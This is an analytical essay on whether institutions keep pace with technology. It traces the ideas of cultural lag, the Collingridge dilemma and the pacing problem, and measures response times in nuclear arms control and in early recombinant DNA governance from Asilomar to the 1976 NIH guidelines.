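# Can institutions keep pace with transformative technology?

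## The claim that technology outruns institutions

Writers have argued for about a century that people gain new technical powers faster than their laws, governments and judgement can adapt, and that the gap is dangerous. An institution here is any lasting body or set of rules through which people act together, such as a legislature, regulator, court, treaty or professional code. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses found lawyers describing law as losing a race with technology in writing on railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet. Many people now make the same argument about artificial intelligence (AI). If they are right, there is a case for slowing the technology or speeding up the institutions. The argument can be checked against actual dates in five cases: nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, ozone-destroying chemicals, AI legislation,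 and the incidents involving AI agents in 2026.

### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn first set out the idea systematically in 1922, in a chapter of his book *Social Change* that Briggle and Mitcham's *Cultural Lag* identifies as the starting point. Cultural lag is the delay between a change in one part of a culture, usually its technology, and the adjustment it forces in another part. Ogburn's best-known example, retold in the textbook chapter *Sources of Social Change*, came from American factories after the Civil War. Machines made work far more dangerous, but under negligence law, an injured worker could sue only the person at fault, typically a fellow worker with little money. States began to pass workers' compensation laws only around 1910, about forty years later.

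Ogburn (1922) also observed a deeper mismatch between culture, which was changing faster than ever, and human biology, which was changing no faster than it had in the past. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, one of the "great questions" he set himself early in life was how an animal with the nature of a cave man adapts to life in a modern city.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell took a gloomier view two years later in *Icarus*, his reply to a hopeful essay on science by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Russell argued that science had given communities more power to act on their collective passions without giving anyone more self-control or kindness. He expected ruling groups to use science for their own ends.

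The mathematician John von Neumann had helped to build the hydrogen bomb and by 1955 was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In *Can We Survive Technology*, von Neumann (1955) wrote that the environment for technical progress had become "both undersized and underorganized". In a passage excerpted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he explained that earlier generations had absorbed faster progress by extending it over a wider area, but the newest technologies had effects on the scale of the Earth, so there was no wider area left. The only safeguard he could see was a long run of small, correct decisions, taken day by day or year by year.

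David Collingridge described the problem as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. The Collingridge dilemma differs from Ogburn's cultural lag, in which legislators act too late, in that it leaves them no obviously right moment to act.

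The most quoted version of this claim is a remark by the biologist E. O. Wilson at a public conversation with James Watson in 2009. Wilson was asked whether people would solve the crises of the next hundred years. Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson* records that he first said yes, if they were honest and smart, and then said that humanity's real problem is that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology".

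Lawyers now mostly speak of the "pacing problem", the subject of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* as the situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In his chapter of the book, he claims that computing power, DNA sequencing and the resolution of brain scans have grown exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower over the same decades. In one of his examples, the US Congress wrote requirements for meeting the standard for ground-level ozone, a component of smog. The requirements made no allowance for a change in the standard, although the same statute obliged the Environmental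 Protection Agency to revise it periodically.

### Three claims that need different evidence

These writers made several different claims, which people still conflate. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), a recent preprint on AI governance, describes both institutional oversight and moral judgement as slow, linear processes that exponential technology outpaces. It is better to separate the lateness of law, the slowness of collective decisions and the shortage of wisdom, because each calls for different evidence and a different remedy.

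The most modest claim is that law arrives late. Supporting it requires the date the harm began, the date of the first rule that dealt with it, and proof, which is easy to forget, that no older law covered the harm in the meantime. Lateness is not a failure in itself, since nobody needed railway law before there were railways.

The claim that collective decision-making is too slow goes further, and a late law does not establish it. Legislators may have had plenty of time but chosen to wait, or not cared. Stronger evidence comes from cases in which enough people wanted to act and tried to, but finished only after the damage was done. A measured slowdown like the one Marchant describes would also support the claim, but it would not show that the process was too slow for any particular danger. Some quick responses count against the strongest form of the claim. In his foreword to the book by Marchant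 and colleagues, Peter French describes the Luddites, English weavers who began smashing textile machines in November 1811. Within months, Parliament made machine-breaking a hanging offence, so it evidently could act fast for machine owners. American workers injured by machines waited decades for the law to respond. In both cases, the law's speed probably depended more on who wanted it than on any fixed pace of institutions.

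Russell and Wilson made a different claim, that human wisdom does not grow with human power. This is the hardest of the three claims to test. Showing that human nature has not changed is not enough, since people with the emotions of hunter-gatherers have also built courts, safety inspectorates and scientific journals, all of which correct individual judgement. Using a bad outcome as proof would make the argument circular. A test would have to show that decision-makers who had the facts and a working institution still chose recklessly, and did so no less often than their predecessors. Ogburn faced a similar difficulty. His concept was popular from the 1920s through the 1950s, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, but critics objected that it was subjective. Somebody has to decide what a well-adjusted society looks like before anyone can say that a society is lagging.

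The remedy depends on why institutions fall behind. If law is merely late, better monitoring and drafting may be enough. If the procedures are too slow, they have to change. If the problem is a lack of wisdom, a faster legislature might only make mistakes sooner.

### Where the delay comes from

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of why rules come slowly. Gregory Dickinson argues against special laws for new technologies, and much of his case rests on the weaknesses of the bodies that would write them.

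Regulators have to guess where a technology is going and how fast, because much of the relevant knowledge is scattered among engineers and users and is out of date by the time anyone collects it. Lawmakers must then either act without the facts or not act at all, which recent writers on AI call the evidence dilemma.

Procedure adds further delay. Administrative lawyers call the gradual hardening of rulemaking in American agencies "ossification". An agency that wants to issue a rule must analyse costs and benefits, sometimes assess environmental effects, satisfy reviewers in the executive branch, and invite and answer public comment. Its lawyers also redraft the text to survive the lawsuit they expect. Each step has a defensible purpose, but together they can take so long that the rule describes, in Dickinson's words, "a world that no longer exists by the time the rule arrives".

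Veto points, meaning offices or bodies whose refusal can stop a proposal, matter even more for statutes. A committee, either chamber of Congress or the president can block an American bill, and a court may strike it down once it becomes law. A treaty has one veto point for each government whose participation it needs.

Lobbying affects all of these. The firms that a rule would constrain have a large, concentrated interest in it, while the public's interest is spread thinly over millions of people. Firms can therefore pay to delay a rule, or to hurry it along if its cost may keep smaller competitors out. When lobbying leads an agency to serve the industry it oversees, economists call it regulatory capture. Capture is easier when an agency has no specialists of its own and has to ask the industry how the technology works. Officials who hope for a job in the industry later also have a reason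 not to press it too hard.

Competition between states also discourages regulation. A government that restricts a technology on its own bears the economic cost and may gain little safety, because the activity can move elsewhere. Bennett Moses gives the small-scale example of people who cross borders to escape restrictions on in vitro fertilisation and surrogacy. The problem is worse with weapons, because each government fears that its rivals will keep developing them, so each waits for the others to stop first.

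Slow institutions can also hold technology back. The US Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company may sell it, so a slow review delays the drug. Dickinson argues that the agency's officials lean towards too much caution, because the public blames them for a harmful drug they approved and hardly notices the patients who went without a good one. Whether technology outruns an institution therefore depends a great deal on whether makers must get permission first or may go ahead until a regulator has a reason to step in.

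### What existing law can do, and what slowness is good for

Bennett Moses thinks the image of a race is misleading because it treats "law" and "technology" as two objects at measurable points on one track. In her view, a new device or practice creates specific problems in specific rules, and these problems are of four kinds. A new activity may need a special law to ban, restrict or encourage it. It may be unclear how an old rule applies. For example, once one woman could carry another's genetic child, a rule about a child's "mother" became ambiguous. A rule may also cover too much or too little in a new setting, or it may become obsolete because the reason for it has gone.

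Judges can deal with much of this. American rules for admitting business records as evidence once assumed paper originals, so many courts adapted them to fit computer printouts. Agencies with technical staff can update details faster than a legislature can. Often there is no gap to fill. Bennett Moses recalls the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocking a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a dispute over a butter churn because there was no law of churns. She writes that existing law handles a new technology without controversy in many cases, though she does not claim most and gives no count. The law professor Joshua Fairfield goes further in *Runaway Technology*, arguing that law can keep up and is often far ahead.

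The objection seriously weakens the claim that institutions respond late, because it means that the absence of a statute naming the technology proves very little. It is less effective against the claim that they decide slowly. Of the four kinds of problem, courts are least able to meet the need for a special law, and Bennett Moses herself says that flexible judges and agencies will not ensure that new situations get the new laws they need. Genetic discrimination is an example. When she wrote in 2007, the American disability statute protected people with an existing impairment but probably not healthy people whose genes put them at risk, and the Supreme Court had read its wording narrowly. Congress closed the gap with a separate act the following year. Courts also act on disputes that have already arisen, which works for a defective churn or even a defective car, but not for a harm that nobody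 can compensate afterwards.

Dickinson considers this backward-looking habit a virtue. His best evidence is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed early, in 1986, to punish hackers who broke into sensitive, mostly governmental, systems. In 1996 Congress extended the act to practically every computer connected to the internet. Because the act punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", prosecutors and employers could then argue that a worker who checked private email against company policy had broken a federal anti-hacking law. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, when it ruled six to three in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. Congress might have done less harm had it moved more slowly. Marchant, who is known for the opposite worry, partly agrees. He told ASU News that nobody should want twenty-year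 statutes for a technology that regulators do not yet understand.

However, the slowness that prevents bad rules also keeps them in place once they exist, and this one took 25 years to correct. Collingridge's dilemma applies to statutes as well as to machines. Dickinson's historical examples also bias the argument, since the printing press, popular magazines and the elevator were all technologies whose harms society could absorb and then repair. These examples are good grounds for patience with similar technologies, but they provide little evidence about the kind von Neumann had in mind.

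### A yardstick for the cases

Whether an institution was too slow depends on how much time it had. This report uses three working definitions to compare institutions' speed across very different technologies. They were written for the five cases and do not come from Ogburn, Marchant or the other authors above.

Response time is the time from the first clear, public warning by experts until the first binding rule takes effect. The window is the time from that warning until the harm becomes very large or hard to undo. An institution keeps pace if an effective response is in place before the window closes. The law can therefore come after the technology, and a response time of twenty years may be fine if the window is fifty. A short response time does not guarantee that an institution keeps pace, because a binding rule can be ineffective. Where an old law already addresses the harm effectively,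 the response may predate the warning.

This takes judgement, because historians can disagree about which warning was the first clear one, and people living through a window do not know when it will close. Some windows never close because the feared harm never appears, and in those cases a slow response was not a failure.

If a technology's capability doubles every D months and an institution takes R months to respond, the capability doubles R/D times in the meantime, growing by a factor of 2^(R/D).

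Suppose a hypothetical machine can forge 10 convincing signatures an hour when experts first warn about it, and its output doubles every 6 months. If Parliament needs 36 months to put a rule in force, output doubles six times in that period, growing by a factor of 2^6 = 64 to 640 forgeries an hour. The factor would be only 2^3 = 8 if Parliament needed 18 months, or if output doubled once a year over the full 36 months.

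Now suppose that banks can cope until the machine reaches 1,000 an hour, a hundred times the original figure, and that beyond this point they give up signatures for good. At one doubling every 6 months, a hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, or 40 months. Parliament, which takes 36 months, acts with four months to spare, even though the machine has become 64 times as productive in the meantime. But if the doubling time is 5 months, banks give up signatures after about 33 months, and Parliament, still taking 36, acts too late.

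The formula describes only the growth of a capability. Real technologies seldom double on schedule for long, and a capability can grow 64-fold without the harm growing as much, since people have to put it to use and others defend themselves. But the formula does show how a rule can be drafted for a weaker technology than the one it will govern. If Parliament's experts settled the wording in month 12, they were considering a machine that made 40 forgeries an hour. When the rule takes effect two years later, it has to govern a machine that makes sixteen times as many.

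## Nuclear weapons and the attempt at international control

Few technologies have prompted expert warnings as early as the atomic bomb did. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium nuclei in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon saw that a bomb might be possible. The American Manhattan Project tested one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, less than seven years after the discovery. By then, some of the scientists involved had warned their governments about the consequences.

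### The warnings

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and open talks on international control. In September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years.

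In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the Secretary of War the memorandum now known as *The "Franck Report"* (1945). The report argued that neither secrecy nor buying up the world's uranium could replace an international agreement, because physicists everywhere knew the basic science and a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have some uranium. A bigger stockpile would not make the United States safe either, since a frightened rival might strike first. The report estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The committee asked the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before using it on Japan, hoping that other countries would then trust an American offer to give it up.

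Truman's advisers on the bomb rejected the idea on 21 June, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, and the memorandum was not made public until early 1946, with some passages censored. The memorandum was a clear warning but not a public one, so it cannot be the starting point for the measure used here. November 1945 is a better date. By then scientists were organising to campaign for international control, and on 15 November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared publicly that no system of safeguards could by itself stop an aggressor from making atomic weapons.

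### How the Baruch Plan would have worked

The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. To prepare the American proposal, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal turned to a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants finished a detailed plan in March. They believed that inspection alone would not work, because a government can use the same uranium and plants for electricity or for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess which it intended. They therefore proposed that no nation should run such plants.

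Bernard Baruch, a financier and Truman's appointee as American delegate, hardened the scheme and presented it to the commission on 14 June as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, including all production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. It alone could do research on atomic explosives. Nations could still use research reactors and produce some power under its licence. This division would make inspection much easier, because the mere existence of a dangerous plant that the Authority did not run would be a violation.

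The Authority would also spread its own plants around the world. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that in the original version, this was meant to keep any country from coming out far ahead if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. Baruch estimated that a country seizing such a plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He concluded that punishment had to be quick and certain, and that none of the five permanent members of the Security Council should be able to veto it. Oppenheimer's group had relied on openness and cooperation instead, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

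The order of the steps caused as much trouble as the veto. Governments would first agree on a charter, the Authority would then survey the world's uranium and thorium, and control would pass to it in stages. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the remaining know-how only when the whole system was working, with penalties in place.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order five days later. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of a treaty taking effect, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

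### Why it failed

The commission approved Baruch's principles by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote did not decide whether the plan would take effect, because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and about when Franck's committee had expected.

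Less than seventeen months passed between Hiroshima and the vote, and in that time governments created a commission, drafted a plan for international ownership of an entire industry and debated it. Historians disagree about why the attempt failed, but slow procedure was not the cause.

One explanation blames the American terms. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained in 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secrets about its atomic research and its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have left the process after the survey with valuable intelligence and its bombs intact. They consider the quarrel over the formal veto pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction was war, and no Security Council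 vote could prevent or guarantee that. Time reported that delegates were already calling the clause "unrealistic" in private on the day of Baruch's speech.

A history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, puts more of the blame on Moscow. A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that even a halt to American bomb production would not have persuaded the Russians to accept inspection.

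Stalin's papers mostly support this account. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. On their own, these cables suggest that a bargain was possible. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and one of his scientific advisers had just warned that the Soviet delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Holloway thinks that Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly while his own scientists worked. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and knew that Truman would not either.

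Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The most fundamental was a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bomber crews where to find the Soviet plants. Better-informed negotiators could not have solved this problem. Agreement would have required different circumstances, perhaps Stalin's death in 1945 or equality between the two countries in both conventional and atomic strength.

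That seems right about 1946, though the American record also gives some support to the claim that wisdom lags behind power. Officials had been told by their own scientists that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, but they mostly preferred longer estimates. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart in 1948, and one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would last until 1956. Leaders who expected a long lead had little reason to trade it away. This argument is weakened, however, because some of those who took the Soviet programme most seriously wanted to bomb it. Several generals favoured a preventive attack, and Bertrand Russell, who had written gloomily about science in 1924, called for the United States to threaten war. Fortunately, Truman's government lacked the bombs and the military intelligence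 for a preventive attack. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, it held 13 bombs at the end of 1947.

The two arsenals then grew from just over 100 bombs in 1949 to more than 10,000 in 1959, doubling about every 18 months. At that rate, they would have grown sixteenfold during six years of treaty negotiations.

### What worked later

Governments did better with narrower aims. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with a much weaker mandate than Baruch's Authority. It owns no national plants and cannot punish anyone. Under its safeguards, governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts against measurements, seals and cameras to detect any diversion to weapons. Franck's committee had proposed much the same in 1945, with exact bookkeeping on "each pound of uranium mined". But checking declared material can miss a secret programme. After the Gulf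 War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, where they had been checking declared material for years. The agency has since asked governments to accept a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could agree on it because each could detect such tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes, because they could not agree on inspections. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, since the signatories went on testing underground. France and China did not sign and tested in the air for years afterwards.

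The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970, is a bargain between unequal parties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. The five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, but promise not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All parties may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Nearly every country has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

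In March 1963, seven years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that, unless efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded, the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970 and to fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

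The treaty was not the only reason fewer countries built nuclear weapons than Kennedy had forecast. His forecast was conditional, and it may have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb enough to pay for one. Physics also limited the spread, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants that are difficult to hide. *Silicon Sovereigns (2025)*, a study of AI and international law, describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that depend on specific, unevenly distributed materials. This dependence gives governments a chokepoint, a single stage at which they can watch or block everyone who tries to build a bomb. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. In that world, safeguards and export controls would have been largely ineffective.

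Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs but relied on American protection, and the United States used the same dependence to make South Korea and Taiwan abandon secret programmes. The superpowers deterred each other from attacking once each could retaliate after absorbing a first strike. There is also a norm against using nuclear weapons. No government has used one in war since Nagasaki, even against opponents who could not reply in kind, as in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. It is hard to say how much of this restraint comes from moral revulsion and how much from fear of setting a precedent.

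### Near misses and the argument about luck

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The American crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and the heat inside was extreme. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Orlov said that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer of the flotilla who happened to be aboard, helped talk the captain out of it. Other veterans dispute parts of Orlov's account.

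On 9 November 1979, a simulation of a massive Soviet missile attack entered the live system by mistake and appeared on screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado. Interceptors took off and bomber crews went on alert. Duty officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and identified the mistake within minutes.

Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system detected what appeared to be five American missiles on their way. He thought a real first strike would involve far more, distrusted the new system and reported the alert as a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

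The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the long peace was to be expected, because nuclear war would be so obviously ruinous that even reckless leaders become careful. On this view, the near misses ended well because people in the chain of command had every reason to check. The 1979 alarm supports this view, since independent sensors existed to catch that kind of error. Governments also learned from the Cuban crisis, after which Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link.

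Robert McNamara, who was Secretary of Defense during that crisis, said late in life that luck had prevented nuclear war. Scott Sagan reached a similar conclusion about the American arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found serious accidents and false warnings that military organisations had played down, and showed that extra safety systems sometimes created new ways to fail. B-59 fits this view better, since no procedure had put Arkhipov on the submarine. The two sides differ mainly over what would have happened if one person had chosen differently. Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide on a launch, and they might have waited for radar to confirm the attack. A nuclear torpedo fired at American warships would have left much less time to reconsider.

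The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk has been low. If the chance of nuclear war in any year is p, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years from 1949 to 2026 is (1 − p)^77. That is about 93 percent for an annual risk of one in a thousand and 46 percent for a risk of one in a hundred, so a tenfold reduction in annual risk only doubles the chance of avoiding war over the whole period.

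Survivors' evidence is also biased. Anyone who studies the record will find that no war has yet killed everyone, whether the danger was small or great, because such a war would have left nobody to study it. This is a good reason not to infer safety from survival. But many possible nuclear wars, such as a single strike in Korea or an exchange between India and Pakistan, would have left plenty of witnesses, so their absence is evidence of restraint. Near misses are also useful evidence because people live to report them, though secrecy hides an unknown number and the best stories come from participants with reputations at stake. On balance, the record suggests partial competence. The systems caught most errors, but on at least one occasion the outcome probably depended on who was present.

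### The end of New START

The superpowers agreed their first limits on long-range nuclear forces in 1972. Their last treaty of this kind, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 delivery vehicles. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time, but the United States did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was expanding, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*. Two days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a six-month informal understanding to do nothing drastic. But according to Kommersant's later account, the two countries had no arms control treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new treaty for the first time since the 1970s. Some Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents survive, but they do not limit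 weapons.

Other restraints weakened in the same year. In March President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman said that arms control talks with Washington should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

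The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026). They set no timetable and did not mention cuts, and China has long objected to three-way limits because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries', according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. The wording comes from a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. A treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles followed two years later, so such a declaration can lead to a treaty, though this one is not yet binding.

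### How far institutions kept pace

Truman signed the first binding rule in August 1946, only nine months after the public warning of November 1945. The act put American atomic facilities under a civilian commission. It bound no other country and did not limit the number of American bombs, so it did nothing about the dangers the scientists had described. The time available to act differed for each of those dangers, so the response time depends on which danger is meant.

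| Danger | When the window closed | First binding international limit | Response time | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second nuclear state | August 1949 | None | None | No |
| Arsenals in the thousands | By 1959 | US-Soviet limits, October 1972 | About 27 years | No |
| Fifteen or more nuclear states | The mid-1970s, on Kennedy's forecast | Non-Proliferation Treaty, March 1970 | About 24 years | Largely |
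| Nuclear war | Still open | Partial rules only | Not settled | Unknown |

Institutions acted far too late to prevent the arms race. The buildup was later partly reversed, with the world's stockpile falling from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but people lived for decades with the risk that those weapons would be used. The spread of weapons to more countries is the best case for patience. A response that took 24 years was fast enough because the chokepoint, the alliances and the cost of a bomb slowed the spread for that long. The IAEA's safeguards were in place in less than twelve years, so the treaty had inspectors it could use from the start.

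New START exposes a flaw in this yardstick, which measures only the time until a rule takes effect. The treaty had an expiry date, so its limits could end while the weapons remained. Institutions had less in force to limit the two largest arsenals at the end of 2026 than in 1972.

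## Genetic engineering from Asilomar to gene-edited babies

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA at chosen points and join pieces from different species. A bacterium that took up this recombinant DNA copied it each time it divided, so researchers could produce almost any gene in bulk. Some feared they might also create a new disease. Because the biologists ran their own laboratories, they could stop the experiments themselves, whereas the Manhattan Project scientists had been able to do little more than advise their governments.

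### The pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop on Long Island, and an instructor there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Biologists grew their DNA in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and Pollack worried that it might carry tumour genes into people. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

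Two years later Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had a much easier method, and used it to give *E. coli* genes for antibiotic resistance. Biologists at a conference in June 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. He and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published their answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* on 26 July 1974 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974).

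They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. They admitted that they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer. Berg (2004), in an essay also called *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalled that many colleagues were dismayed but everyone observed the moratorium.

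### Matching containment to risk

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists. The participants had almost no data on the hazards when they decided whether to end the pause. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* proposed letting most work resume, with stricter precautions where the estimated risk was higher.

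| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
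| High | Some work with disease-causing organisms | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Because they could not live outside the laboratory, they should be harmless even if someone carelessly broke the procedures that physical barriers depend on. The participants still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, even with the best precautions then available. They called all these assignments provisional and expected to revise them up or down as they learned more.

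An NIH committee then spent most of the year turning the recommendations into detailed rules. Donald Fredrickson, the new NIH director, insisted on a public hearing although no law required one, and released the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They applied from that day to the agency's own laboratories, grantees and contractors. NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. One of the new levels of biological containment required bacteria so weak that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

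The response time from the letter to the guidelines was just under 23 months, or three years if counted from the conference of June 1973. Fredrickson kept it this short partly by refusing to wait for an environmental impact statement, which the NIH finished only in October 1977. Waiting would have extended the 23 months to about 39. As he explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, scientists were already becoming less willing to follow the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar.

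The rule was binding only on research that the NIH funded, and the agency's main sanction was to withhold money. Other federal agencies soon imposed the same rules on work they funded, but private companies were free to ignore them. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that most companies complied anyway. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed, though several states and towns made their own rules.

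### How the rules loosened

By Fredrickson's account, the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months of their release. The drafters had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. But the guidelines contained no procedure for amending them, and the NIH took longer to correct them than everyone involved had taken to produce them. The revised version took effect only in January 1979.

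The new version did include an amendment procedure, and the NIH then loosened the restrictions quickly. In January 1980 it relaxed the physical precautions for many experiments with K-12, which biologists used in about 80 percent of studies. Eighteen months later it exempted K-12 work altogether. But a proposal to make the whole scheme voluntary failed, and the remaining rules stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Berg and Singer (1995) noted in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught them.

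Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. Since the feared harm never appeared, nobody can say whether 23 months would have been fast enough. It is also unclear whether the precautions would have worked. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, points out that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. She also imagines a catastrophic organism that escapes about once a month. Precautions that halved the chance of escape would delay the catastrophe by only about a month.

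### Why the biologists were quick

Few laboratories could do this work in 1974, and most of the leading researchers knew one another. Fredrickson describes a largely self-regulating profession whose members judged each other's grant proposals and depended on public money. Colleagues' disapproval therefore mattered even before the NIH made the rules a condition of funding. The letter's signatories also asked researchers to forgo only a few experiments, partly so that they would agree.

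Fear of lawsuits and regulation also helped the scientists at Asilomar reach agreement. On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if someone fell ill and sued. Participants later remembered the talk as a shock that pushed them to agree on recommendations the next day. Many also expected politicians to regulate the field if scientists did not do it themselves.

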